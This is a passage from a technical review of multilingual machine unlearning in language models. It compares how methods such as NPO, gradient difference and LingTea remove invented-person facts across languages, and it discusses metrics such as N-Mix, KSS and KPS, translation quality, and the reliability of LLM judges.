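COVER's score also gives all held-out languages equal weight in an average, so it can be high even when the set hardly reaches one of them. The ranker uses the worst margin, but only as one of six numbers. A developer with many users in one language could give that language more weight in the average.

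### Giving some languages more weight

Removal can be faster in some languages than in others. When Hwang and colleagues used NPO to remove knowledge of two people from Qwen2.5 in four Latin-script languages at once, the probability of the correct answers fell by 55 per cent in the two high-resource languages and by 38 per cent in the two low-resource ones. In Gemma3, it fell by 40 per cent in the high-resource languages and 64 per cent in the low-resource ones. Giving every removal language equal weight therefore isn't necessarily best.

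Skow and colleagues tried setting the weights from gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to alter its answer to an example. For each pair of languages, they calculated how far the gradients for the same harmless example point in the same direction, counting opposed gradients as zero. Call the average $C_{s,t}$. They then chose weights $\pi_s$ for the removal languages to make the worst-covered held-out language as well covered as possible:

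$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\in T}\;\sum_{s\in S}\pi_s\,C_{s,t}$$

The weights add up to 1, and each lies between 0.20 and 0.45. With three removal languages, a weight of 0.45 multiplies a language's forget loss by 1.35, and a weight of 0.20 multiplies it by 0.6.

With English, Arabic and Chinese as the removal languages, the calculated weights cut the share of Qwen's answers that gave the complete fact from 34.4 to 25.7 per cent. Nonsense output stayed below 1 per cent, and Qwen's recall rose slightly on the facts it was meant to keep. With English, Arabic and Japanese, the same share fell from 31.8 to 26.3 per cent for Llama, but its nonsense output rose from 5.7 to 18.5 per cent.

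Two control runs on Qwen cast doubt on whether the exact weights matter, because other weights gave most of the same benefit. With English, Arabic and Japanese, complete disclosure was 34.3 per cent with equal weights and 29.6 per cent with the calculated weights. Swapping the weights for Arabic and Japanese gave 30.9 per cent, and simply favouring English gave 31.7 per cent.

The stopping rule may explain this. A run can't end until removal reaches 90 per cent in each removal language, and a language with a low weight takes longer to reach that level. Unequal weights could therefore prolong training and increase removal in every language, whichever one they favour. Longer training would also fit the increase in Llama's nonsense output. Comparing the weightings after the same number of updates would test this explanation.

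### Translating the examples

Most of the studies use machine translation to produce examples in the chosen languages, and Skow and colleagues document their process in the most detail. They compared nine language models with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, on TOFU questions and answers in up to 40 languages. GPT-5.4 judged each pair of translations with their sources hidden. GPT-5.2-chat did best, winning 94.8 per cent of its comparisons on average. However, GPT-5.4 might favour a familiar style, since both models come from the same company. Beating NLLB-200 also doesn't guarantee a good translation.

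The comparison also bears on Lu and Koehn's false-news experiment, because they used NLLB-200 for their translations. The judge rated how well each translation preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2-chat scored 2.2 points higher than NLLB-200 in Armenian and 1.5 higher in Hausa, so garbled text may have affected Lu and Koehn's results in those languages. But the gap was even larger in Simplified Chinese, at 3.0 points, which makes it unlikely that poor translation alone explains why falsehoods spread less from low-resource languages. The ratings also come from short questions and answers, not news articles.

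Skow and colleagues combined several automatic measures to check absolute quality. COMETKiwi, a model that estimates translation quality without a human translation for comparison, scored the texts. They also used NLLB-200 to translate the texts back into English, then measured how closely the result matched the original in wording and meaning. A language was excluded from teaching if it was an extreme outlier on at least two measures, which ruled out only four: Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian.

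This test is lenient, because a language fails only if its scores are far below the median for all the languages. Mediocre translations would pass if most low-resource languages had them. In 19 languages, more than half of the question-and-answer pairs failed at some step, but that alone didn't exclude a language. Translating back into English is also an ambiguous check, since a score can be low because NLLB-200 mistranslated a good translation. Still, Dyula's failure supports the suspicion that some of the forget examples in Lu and Koehn's 20-language trial were badly translated.

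A fluent translation of a question can still change which answers are correct. For example, Shao and colleagues note that a translator might turn "which city" into "where", which would make a country or a venue correct too. They therefore gave the translating model the English question along with a structured description of the fact and the expected type of answer. A model then translated the result back into English without seeing the original, and a second model reviewed every item. People checked 20 random samples of 100 items that had passed.

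Hwang and colleagues took a similar precaution by including a definition of each attribute in the translation prompt. Human annotators compared the back-translations with the original English, but no native speakers read the translations themselves. As Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, this check can miss unnatural phrasing, because awkward Thai can translate back into good English.

Xiang and colleagues say they chose close translation deliberately, because it lets them compare languages without differences in wording or level of detail. They add that real documents sometimes contain the same sensitive information in nearly parallel form in several languages. Multilingual official notices do, but a person's details more often appear in texts written independently. A forget set of close translations may then miss the phrasings from which the model learned the facts.

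### Human translations of real news

Skow and colleagues also tested COVER on LORELEI, a collection of news documents for languages with few resources. They used 100 documents with human translations, in English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. COVER and fixed coverage again chose the same languages.

When the prompt was the beginning of a document, COVER's choice of languages reduced residual access in the held-out languages by 6.1 per cent for Aya and 2.6 per cent for Qwen, compared with an average choice. When the prompt came from the middle, the reductions were 2.0 and 0.9 per cent. The reductions for prompts from the beginning equal 4.6 and 2.3 percentage points, which implies that an average choice left about 75 per cent of access in Aya and 89 per cent in Qwen. Most of the access remained even with COVER. With COVER's choice, Aya's continuations of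 documents that it should have kept also matched the originals less closely than with an average choice.

The smaller gains don't show that human translations work worse than machine translations, because the task and the languages changed too. Continuing a news article is different from answering a question about an invented author. A fair comparison would remove the same documents twice, once with human translations and once with machine translations, and test both with questions written by native speakers. None of these studies has done that, so it is still unknown how much translation quality affects removal.

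### Texts written in the language

The third option is to use text originally written in the language. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) uses such text, although a model wrote it. The dataset covers 1,000 invented actors and film directors, 200 in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each person has a biography of about 200 to 350 words and 20 questions and answers about details such as a first film, an award, a hobby and a phone number.

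Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the biographies directly in each language. When it invented the details itself, it kept reusing the same few. In a sample of 50 Italian biographies, only 46 per cent of the names were distinct. The researchers therefore drew names, birthplaces and other details from outside lists first and then had the model write the biographies, which raised the share of distinct names to 100 per cent. They also matched the places to the language, so the Spanish-language actors come from Spain and the English-language ones from the United Kingdom.

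Each person in FAME appears in only one language. This resembles a deletion request from somebody whom the model knows mainly through French sources, for instance. As it stands, FAME doesn't measure whether unlearning transfers between languages, because the questions about a French actor have no English version. Translating those questions into English, while leaving the forget examples in French, would show whether the model can still give his details in English.

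Unlike TOFU, one version of FAME tests whether a model can forget some facts about a person and keep others. Someone may, for example, want their phone number deleted but their films remembered. Savelli and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the whole dataset and then tried several unlearning methods. The table shows how much the model's answers about the facts it was meant to forget overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

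| Model | Whole people removed | Selected facts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Reference model | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Gradient difference | 63.8 | 77.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 38.1 | 64.6 |
| Training to refuse | 0.1 | 65.4 |

All three methods removed less when the model had to keep other facts about the same person. The retain examples mention that person by name, which may make the facts targeted for removal easier to retrieve. Training the model to refuse scored far too well when the target was everything about a person, since a refusal shares almost no words with an answer.

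Savelli and colleagues combined the scores for the five languages, so their results don't show whether removal was harder in Italian than in English. All five languages are well supported and use the Latin alphabet. A single model generated the text from fixed instructions, so even though it isn't a translation, it may be more uniform than what people would write.

Sometimes a developer wants removal to affect only one language and not spread to others. Shao and colleagues built a test in which the model should stop answering questions about a topic, such as the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics, in one language and keep answering them in the others. In this test, removal also affected the languages it was meant to spare. They present it as a stress test and not as true deletion, and they trained no reference model for it, because facts kept in the other languages could become available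 again in the language they were removed from.

### Which language to keep

Researchers have paid much less attention to the language of the retain set than to that of the forget set. Like Xiang and colleagues, Shao and colleagues use retain examples in the removal language, even though they test the model in ten languages. If the forget examples are in German and the retain examples in English, training can meet both objectives by making the model worse at German, as may have happened in Lu and Koehn's experiment. Using German retain examples penalizes that decline, which pushes the model to distinguish the unwanted German content from the rest.

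But matching doesn't directly protect the languages left out of training. A developer could add retain examples in those languages. These are easier to add than forget examples because their content is harmless and the same texts can be reused for many requests. COVER already requires about 200 retain examples in every candidate language.

Adding retain examples in a language not used for removal might also interfere with the removal. Suppose a developer uses German examples to remove a model's knowledge of an author, and adds Turkish questions about other authors to the retain set. Training on those questions would preserve the model's general ability to answer questions about authors in Turkish. It might preserve its ability to answer Turkish questions about the removed author too, since the removal can reach Turkish only through whatever the two languages share in the model.

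The available experiments can't settle this. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* compares English-only with multilingual unlearning and scores the retained facts in five languages, but it doesn't separate the effect of the retain set's language from that of the forget set's. A direct test would keep the forget examples in German and compare retain sets in German, in English and in all the test languages, with the same total number of examples in each. It would also have to measure both forgotten and retained facts in every language, because a retain set that preserves the retained facts well in Turkish might do so by also preserving the facts about the forgotten author in that language.

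## What removal costs, and how the scores can mislead

A retain set mainly protects what it contains, so unlearning can still damage a model in three ways. The model may lose facts it was supposed to keep, such as details about authors it wasn't meant to forget. Its general ability in a language may decline, so that it writes poor Korean on any topic. It may also stop answering in the language of the question. One test can't cover all three. For example, a model that answers every Korean question correctly but in English has kept its facts, yet someone who reads only Korean can't use its answers.

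### One, three or six removal languages

The obvious way to stop content leaking through other languages is to supply forget examples in those languages too. Skow and colleagues tried this with all six languages in which the nine models from their language-selection trials had learned the TOFU facts. The table compares the results with those of removal in English alone and in the best set of three languages.

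| Removal languages | Answers giving the complete fact | Unreadable answers | Loss of retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.553 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Best three | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| All six | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

The first two columns of figures are shares of the models' written answers to questions about the removed facts. The last column shows how much the average probability of the right answer fell on 50 retained facts in each of the six languages.

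Extending unlearning from English to all six languages cut complete disclosure by three quarters and increased unreadable output more than fivefold, but hardly changed the loss of retained facts. Covering all six did damage retained facts more than covering the best three, which is the only comparison in these figures that supports Skow and colleagues' claim that covering every language increases this damage. They chose those three after seeing the results, partly for their low damage to retained facts, so the selection itself explains part of the difference. A developer who had to choose three languages in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

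The figures for unreadable output are averages over all six languages, including those without forget examples. If all the unreadable output were in the languages used for removal, it would make up about 19 per cent of English answers after removal in English alone, 26 per cent of answers in the three removal languages after removal in three, and 17 per cent of answers after removal in all six. Adding languages would then spread the damage more widely without making it worse in each one.

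Skow and colleagues' trials of language weights suggest that the nonsense is indeed concentrated in the removal languages. The researchers report averages for all six languages and for the three without forget examples, and the next table's figures for the removal languages are calculated from those two averages. All the runs in the table gave the removal languages equal weight.

| Model and removal languages | Unreadable: removal languages | Unreadable: other languages | Only the requested language: removal languages | Only the requested language: other languages |
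|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English, Arabic, Chinese | 1.2% | 0.1% | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen: English, Arabic, Japanese | 3.5% | 1.0% | 82% | 94% |
| Llama: English, Arabic, Japanese | 10.9% | 0.5% | 74% | 92% |

In a check before unlearning, 99 per cent of both models' answers were entirely in the requested language. After unlearning, when the requested language was one of the removal languages, about a quarter of Llama's answers were not entirely in that language. Even if that quarter includes every unreadable answer, about 15 per cent of the answers were readable but at least partly in another language.

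A reference model would answer a question about a removed author with a fluent guess, so nonsense is a fault even on these questions. An outsider can also see from it that something has been removed. But it doesn't prove that the model writes nonsense about other subjects, which have to be tested separately.

The models also lost more retained facts than a fall of 0.13 in probability might suggest. Before unlearning, the models trained on the script-diverse group gave the complete fact in 89 to 94 per cent of their answers. After unlearning with the three languages COVER chose, they did so for 71 per cent of retained facts (Aya), 72 per cent (Qwen) and 80 per cent (Llama). The comparison is approximate because the later test left out Arabic for Qwen and Llama and may have used different questions. In the LUME trial, the set of languages that removed the most also lowered retained probability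 by 1.3 points more than an average set did. The set chosen by fixed coverage removed much less and lowered retained probability by 3.2 points less than the average.

### Damage in languages nobody touched

Farashah and colleagues removed facts about only two authors from Aya, in one language at a time. To check for general damage, they measured the model's perplexity on ordinary web text in ten languages. The table shows how much perplexity rose after unlearning.

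| Removal language | Average rise over ten languages | Language with the largest rise | Rise in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | Indonesian | 0.71 |
| French | 1.02 | Indonesian | 1.33 |
| Arabic | 1.14 | Arabic | 1.43 |
| Japanese | 1.19 | Japanese | 1.77 |
| Russian | 0.73 | Russian | 1.12 |
| Farsi | 1.44 | Farsi | 2.57 |
| Korean | 0.88 | Japanese | 1.09 |
| Hindi | 1.25 | Farsi | 1.56 |
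| Hebrew | 0.88 | Hebrew | 1.44 |
| Indonesian | 0.82 | Indonesian | 1.45 |

In six cases, the largest rise was in the removal language. In the other four, it was in a language for which the developers had supplied no forget examples. Someone who removed content in French and then checked only the model's French would miss the larger rise in Indonesian.

The ranking of languages is less reliable than it looks, because it uses absolute rises in perplexity, which depend on the starting value. A 10 per cent rise adds 0.5 to a perplexity of 5 and 1.5 to a perplexity of 15. A language with a high starting perplexity can therefore rank as the most damaged even if its relative loss is no greater than that of other languages. Tokenisers also split some scripts into smaller pieces than others, which makes raw perplexities hard to compare. Dividing each rise by the starting value would be a fairer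 way to identify the most damaged language.

Unlearning in English did the least harm. The perplexities don't support Farashah and colleagues' broader conclusion that unlearning is more stable in high-resource languages. Perplexity rose by an average of 0.98 for their four best-resourced languages, 1.02 for the middle three and 0.98 for the three with the least text. Without English, the best-resourced group has the largest average rise of the three.

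Retained facts followed a more regular pattern. The probability of correct answers about the other 198 authors fell most in the removal language and less in others. Broadly, retained facts suffered in the same languages where removal took effect. This is a problem for anyone who relies on transfer to save translation work, since the harm seems to spread with the removal. It is a particular risk for methods that alter components all languages share. NPO preserved retained facts best, but it also removed the least.

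Hwang and colleagues match the methods in μ²-Bench on retained facts, then measure general ability separately with TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test. They report one overall figure for each model, which could hide a collapse in a single language. Lu and Koehn, by contrast, reported ability for each language.

### Answers in the wrong language

A model that switches languages can look as if it has forgotten everything. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* describes a case where this happened on almost every question. Qwen2-7B first learned, almost perfectly, the answers to seven questions about each of 40 invented people (gender, birthday, job, residence, religion, education and hobby) in five languages. The developers then removed some of the people using forget examples in English only.

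They scored the answers by exact match and word overlap with a reference answer. They also asked ChatGPT whether each answer contained the same information as the reference, whatever language it was in. The table shows the results for gradient difference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question language | Removed facts, exact match | Removed facts, by meaning | Retained facts, exact match | Retained facts, by meaning |
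|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

After unlearning, Qwen answered nearly every question in Chinese, often correctly. A Chinese answer can't match an English, German, Korean or Russian reference, so the exact-match scores in those four languages were zero for both removed and retained facts. A developer who looked only at the removed facts would report perfect forgetting, and one who also looked at the retained facts might conclude that unlearning had destroyed the model.

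The scores by meaning are also rough. The scores for removed facts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests a forget set of two people and 14 questions per language. The gap between German and Korean would then be three questions. Some of the right answers will also be guesses, because gender has only two options and religion and education have three each. A model that picked at random from the lists used to build the profiles would score about 20 per cent. The model clearly kept some of the removed facts it had learned in English, but not necessarily 43 per cent of them.

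Matching can also overstate how much a model remembers. Llama 2, which kept answering in the right language, scored 0.87 for word overlap on the removed English facts but only 0.36 for exact match and 0.43 by meaning. The answers came from templates, so a sentence that gives the wrong hobby can still share most of its words with the correct answer, and a high overlap score may reflect the template more than knowledge of the fact.

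Farashah and colleagues left word overlap out of their evaluation because it works especially poorly for languages such as Arabic and Farsi, which express much of their grammar within words. In Arabic, "and", "the" and "his" attach to the noun, so a correct answer phrased slightly differently may share few complete words with the reference.

### Detecting the switch with N-Mix

The same study introduces the N-gram-based Language-Mix score, or N-Mix, to measure language confusion. It divides an answer into overlapping runs of $n$ consecutive words (n-grams), passes each to a language detector, and counts those that aren't in the language of the question $q$:

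$$\text{N-Mix}_n=\frac{100}{|S_n|}\sum_{s\in S_n}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{lang}(s)\neq\text{lang}(q)\right]$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of n-grams, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the languages differ and 0 when they don't. The reported score is the average for $n=3$ to $6$. Suppose the answer to an English question has four English words followed by four Spanish ones. It contains six 3-grams. If the detector labels each 3-gram by the language of most of its words, three are Spanish, and the score for $n=3$ is 50. A detector applied to the whole sentence would return only one language and miss the mixture.

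After the English-only removal, Qwen2 scored 100 on questions in English, German and Russian, 96 in Korean and 0 in Chinese. Llama 3.1, tested on a different set of five languages, scored 99 on English questions, which it tended to answer in Spanish. It scored 9 in German and below 1 in the other three languages. Llama 2, which was trained on little non-English text, scored below 4 in every language.

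The proposed explanation is that a model can easily satisfy the forget loss by switching languages. Gradient ascent on English examples makes the English words of an answer less likely, and a model that knows the same answer in Chinese can shift probability to the Chinese words. Two control runs support this. When Qwen2 had learned the facts only in English, removal in English caused almost no confusion (an N-Mix of 0.13), as expected if it had no Chinese version to switch to. When the forget examples covered all five languages, the average score was 0.4 for Qwen2 and 0.5 for Llama 3.1.

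Skow and colleagues' results fit too, since answers strayed from the requested language more often in the removal languages than in the others. Covering only some languages can be awkward because the model can still switch to the rest, which in their case were three of the six. Adding more removal languages increased unreadable output in their trials, but it might reduce how often the model answers in the wrong language.

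The explanation has gaps. It accounts for Qwen2 switching out of English, but there were no German, Korean or Russian forget examples to push it out of those languages. Llama 3.1 mostly answered in the question's language when the question wasn't in English. The study suggests that models switch to the language they represent most like English, based on the similarity of first-layer activations, where 1 means identical. For Qwen2, Chinese scored highest at 0.90, and German scored 0.87. For Llama 3.1, Spanish scored highest at 0.94, and German scored 0.93. These differences are too small to explain much about why a model switches to one language rather than another.

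N-Mix is a useful warning because, when it is high, scores based on matching a reference are meaningless for that language. It doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, and nonsense in the right language can score zero. Scores based on probability have a similar weakness to reference matching, because the English wording of an answer can become very unlikely while the Chinese wording becomes the model's first choice. Scoring Chinese answers to English questions separately would reveal this.

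### Scoring each fact across all languages

Most of the scores so far measure unlearning in one language at a time. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much of each fact is gone across all languages. They taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, removed 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the people in the same eight, and held out Afrikaans and Spanish.

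Their Knowledge Separability Score, or KSS, starts with a forgetting score for each fact $i$ over a set of languages $L$:

$$S_i=1-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}s_{i,l}$$

The value $s_{i,l}$ can be the probability per token of the right answer in language $l$, or a judge's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With verdicts, a fact that the model still gets right in two of eight languages has a forgetting score of 0.75. After successful removal, the removed facts should have high scores and the retained facts low ones.

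KSS has two versions. KSS-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen removed fact has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen retained fact, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. KSS-PR ranks all the facts from most to least forgotten and measures how free the top of the list is of retained facts. Suppose 2 facts were removed and 100 retained, and unlearning damaged 4 retained facts so badly that they rank above both removed ones. Each removed fact still ranks above 96 of the 100 retained facts, so KSS-ROC is 0.96. But removed facts make up only one of the top five and two of the top six, and averaging those two shares gives a KSS-PR of about 0.27.

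This happened with pruning, which deletes units in the network that respond more to the forget set than to the retain set. The table gives the probability-based scores for removing 1 per cent of the people.

| Method | KSS-ROC, trained languages | KSS-PR, trained languages | KSS-ROC, held-out languages | KSS-PR, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
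| Gradient ascent | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Pruning | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

In the trained languages, pruning and gradient difference had the same KSS-ROC, but pruning made many more retained facts look forgotten, which KSS-ROC alone would not show.

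The low scores in Afrikaans and Spanish may mean that unlearning is harder in held-out languages, which is how Hwang and colleagues interpret them, but a model can also score low in a language in which it never recalled the facts well. If it can't answer questions about retained people in Afrikaans, removed and retained facts will look alike no matter how well removal worked.

KSS can also show complete separation between removed and retained facts when removal has failed entirely in one language. Suppose the model still answers correctly about every removed fact in Russian but fails in the other seven trained languages, and answers correctly about every retained fact in all eight. Each removed fact then scores 0.875 and each retained fact scores 0. The two groups don't overlap, so both versions of KSS equal 1.

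Another problem is that the original KSS has no reference model. In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues express it as a percentage above or below the reference model's score, so an unlearned model that scores 0.76 against the reference model's 0.95 gets −20 per cent. They treat higher values as better even above zero, but a model that separates the facts more sharply than the reference model, which never saw them, has probably suppressed them too much.

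### What survives elsewhere

The Knowledge Persistence Score, or KPS, looks for leaks like the Russian one. It takes the removed facts that the model fails to give in a base language $a$ and counts how many it still gives in each comparison language $b$ from a set $B$:

$$\text{KPS}(a,B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\frac{\text{removed facts failed in }a\text{ but answered in }b}{\text{removed facts failed in }a}$$

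Suppose the model fails eight of ten removed facts in English. If it answers two of those eight correctly in German and four in Bengali, the shares are 0.25 and 0.50. The KPS for English is their average, 0.375, and a lower score is better.

After NPO removed 1 per cent of the people, the average KPS was 0.15 when the comparison languages were trained ones and 0.10 when they were held out. The figures were 0.37 and 0.12 at 3 per cent, and 0.31 and 0.15 at 5 per cent, so the larger deletion requests left more knowledge behind than the smallest one. The stopping rule may be partly responsible, because Hwang and colleagues chose each checkpoint by how well the model kept the facts it was meant to retain. A run with more to remove may have made less progress by that point.

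A check in English was the best evidence of removal in this experiment, where the forget examples covered all eight languages. When the model did not give a removed fact in English, it gave that fact in another trained language 7 per cent of the time after the smallest request and 17 per cent after each of the two larger ones. For Tamil, the figures were 17, 44 and 40 per cent. An English check would be much weaker evidence after English-only removal, as Lu and Koehn's false-news results show.

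Even the 7 per cent may understate the risk, because it is the average for a single comparison language and an attacker can try all seven. A fact that fails in English remains available in an average of 0.49 languages out of the seven. The share of such facts that someone could retrieve in at least one language is therefore between 7 and 49 per cent, depending on how much the leaks overlap. That share would be worth reporting alongside KPS.

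KPS is also insufficient on its own. A model that answers nothing correctly gets a perfect score of zero. So does a model that has forgotten only one of ten facts, as long as it has forgotten that fact in every language, because KPS excludes the nine facts it still answers correctly in the base language.

### Can a model judge answers in many languages?

KPS, one form of KSS and the scores by meaning all use a language model to judge whether an answer is right. The model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected language, which matching can't do. But its errors affect the scores, and they may be more common in some languages than in others.

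*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* checked its ChatGPT judge on a fairly easy case. ChatGPT's verdicts on Llama 2's removed facts were identical to the exact-match results in four languages and differed by one question in English, but Llama 2 was giving short, templated answers in the right language. The study needed a judge for Qwen2's Chinese answers to German questions, which are harder to assess, and the agreement on Llama 2 is weak evidence that ChatGPT judges them correctly. A separate test did confirm that ChatGPT could match reference sentences across languages, though these were clean sentences and not the output of a damaged model.

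Skow and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, with a person who rated 192 facts without seeing the model's verdicts. They sampled 120 answers, half of them cases where Qwen and a second judge, GPT-5.4, disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Decision | Agreement | Kappa | Judge's rate minus the person's |
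|---|---|---|---|
| None, partial or full disclosure of a fact | 81.8% | 0.64 | – |
| Complete disclosure | 94.7% | 0.86 | −4.1 points |
| Any disclosure | 88.6% | 0.77 | −11.4 points |

The judge was good at recognising complete leaks but much worse at noticing partial ones. Skow and colleagues report some disclosure in 47 to 57 per cent of answers in their main comparison of language sets. If the same error applies there, the true figures would be about 11 percentage points higher. Comparisons between methods would still hold if the error were the same size for each, but estimates of how much each method leaks would be too low. The check also relied on a single human rater and on answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model than any in the main experiments.

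None of these checks reports agreement with human readers for each language. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues tried to make judging easier by translating every answer into English with NLLB-200 before GPT-4o-mini compared it with the translated reference. The judge then doesn't have to process Tamil, but the method adds a translator that did poorly in Skow and colleagues' comparison. The translator could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, or make a garbled answer sound right.

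Errors of this kind could produce some of the pattern in KPS. If the translator or the judge misses correct answers in Tamil, those facts count as forgotten in Tamil while the model still gives them in English and German, which raises Tamil's KPS. The same would happen if the model already wrote poor Tamil before unlearning. Tamil readers could separate these explanations by rating a sample of answers from before and after unlearning.

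## Methods built to carry removal across languages

Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU all come from research on unlearning in English. They can run on forget examples in several languages, but they don't account for a model being much stronger in some languages than in others, or storing part of a fact in a form that several languages share. Three newer methods do account for this. LingTea changes the retain loss, UNLEARN removes chosen directions from the weights, and MUTE updates only one layer.

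### LingTea: copying the old model only where it is good

KL regularisation keeps the unlearned model's predictions close to the starting model's, which works badly in languages the starting model never learned well. If the starting model writes poor Swahili, the unlearned model learns to copy it. Ordinary training on the retain texts avoids this, but it discards the information in the starting model's predictions about which other words would also have fitted.

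Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed mixing the two. For a retain text of $T$ tokens, with $p_0$ for the starting model, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_0(\cdot|x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x_{<t})\bigr),\qquad L_{\text{LM}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t|x_{<t})$$

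LingTea weights them by κ, the average probability that the starting model gives to the text's actual tokens:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\kappa\,L_{\text{KL}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{LM}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_0(x_t|x_{<t})$$

If κ is 0.6 for an English sentence and 0.1 for its Swahili translation, the loss is 60 per cent imitation and 40 per cent ordinary training for the English sentence, and 10 and 90 per cent respectively for the Swahili one. The forget updates use plain gradient ascent. Training alternates between forget and retain updates and picks a language at random for each text.

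The formula has no term for language, so a difficult English sentence also gets a low κ. Choi and colleagues count this as an advantage. However, κ is a single number for the whole text, so it can't quite give the fine control over individual tokens that they attribute to it.

They tested the method on the multilingual model families XGLM and BLOOM, at sizes from 560 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they took 32 sentences from a translation benchmark and removed them from the models in ten languages at once. They then scored how often the model's first choice for the next token was correct. The table gives the results for the largest BLOOM model, with perplexity (lower is better) in the last column.

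| Method | Removed sentences, English | Removed sentences, low-resource | Other sentences, English | Other sentences, low-resource | Perplexity, other low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8% | 27.2% | 36.6% | 27.0% | 155 |
| Gradient difference | 25.5% | 15.0% | 35.6% | 25.2% | 312 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 21.3% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 25.3% | 785 |
| LingTea | 17.8% | 17.0% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 233 |
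| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8% | 9.2% | 35.7% | 26.9% | 162 |

LingTea removed more in English than the other two methods that handled all the languages together. Gradient difference removed slightly more in the low-resource languages, which were the reason for the new loss, but it also did more damage to other text. The pattern was the same in the larger XGLM model, where low-resource perplexity was about 6,900 after gradient difference and 173 after LingTea. The best evidence for the mixture is that KL alone raised that model's English perplexity to about 26,000, compared with 102 with LingTea.

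A more basic problem with this experiment is that there is no sign that BLOOM had memorised the sentences it was supposed to forget. Before unlearning, it predicted 35.8 per cent of the tokens in those sentences and 36.6 per cent in unrelated ones. A reference model would presumably score about the same, and LingTea's 17.8 per cent would then be over-suppression. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences stand in for private data, which was not available in parallel translations.

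Their second experiment avoids this because it tests simple facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, and the models could already answer many of the questions. BLOOM's accuracy on 32 English facts fell from 50 to 20 per cent, while its accuracy on other facts stayed at 47 per cent. The smallest XGLM model's accuracy fell only from 28 to 25 per cent.

LingTea samples languages at random, which takes about as long as unlearning a single language, whereas unlearning them one at a time takes longer with each added language. But unlearning each language separately removed far more, as the last row of the table shows. When Choi and colleagues multiplied the number of sentences to be removed by up to four, accuracy on them stopped falling, whether they removed the sentences together or in sequence. They also tested only languages for which they had supplied forget examples, so their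 trials did not measure how far removal spreads to other languages.

### LingTea in μ²-Bench

Hwang and colleagues, who did not develop LingTea, tested it on held-out languages and on much larger models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their benchmark describes 250 invented people in 12 languages, with 20 attributes each, such as job, hobby and biggest fear. They trained the models on 200 of these people and kept the other 50 to check whether a model's answers about a removed person resemble its answers about someone it was never trained on.

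In the first setting, the models learn and unlearn in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the held-out languages are Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. In the second, they learn and unlearn in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and the held-out languages are English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu. Hwang and colleagues removed information about 2, 6 or 10 people. They ran 12 experiments, covering two models, two settings and three numbers of people, and used seven measures in each, for 84 comparisons.

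Compared with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, LingTea came first in 58 of 84 cases (69 per cent) in the removal languages and in 72 of 84 (86 per cent) in the held-out languages. Hwang and colleagues conclude that removal from a multilingual model needs methods designed for the purpose.

A method can outperform others and still fail to remove the information. The next table covers the case where six people were removed and shows how often the models still answered questions about them correctly, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

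| Model and setting | Language group | Before unlearning | Gradient difference | LingTea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first setting | Removal | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma, first setting | Held-out | 80% | 78% | 71% |
| Gemma, second setting | Removal | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemma, second setting | Held-out | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen, first setting | Removal | 100% | 88% | 35% |
| Qwen, first setting | Held-out | 41% | 33% | 16% |
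| Qwen, second setting | Removal | 100% | 34% | 5% |
| Qwen, second setting | Held-out | 27% | 13% | 5% |

After LingTea, Gemma still gave more than nine in ten of the right answers in the languages used for removal. A developer who had promised to delete the data on those six people couldn't call that a success, whatever the ranking. In the second setting, Qwen was right only 5 per cent of the time, which suggests over-suppression. The attributes come from fixed lists of 4 to 20 values, so a model that picked at random would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

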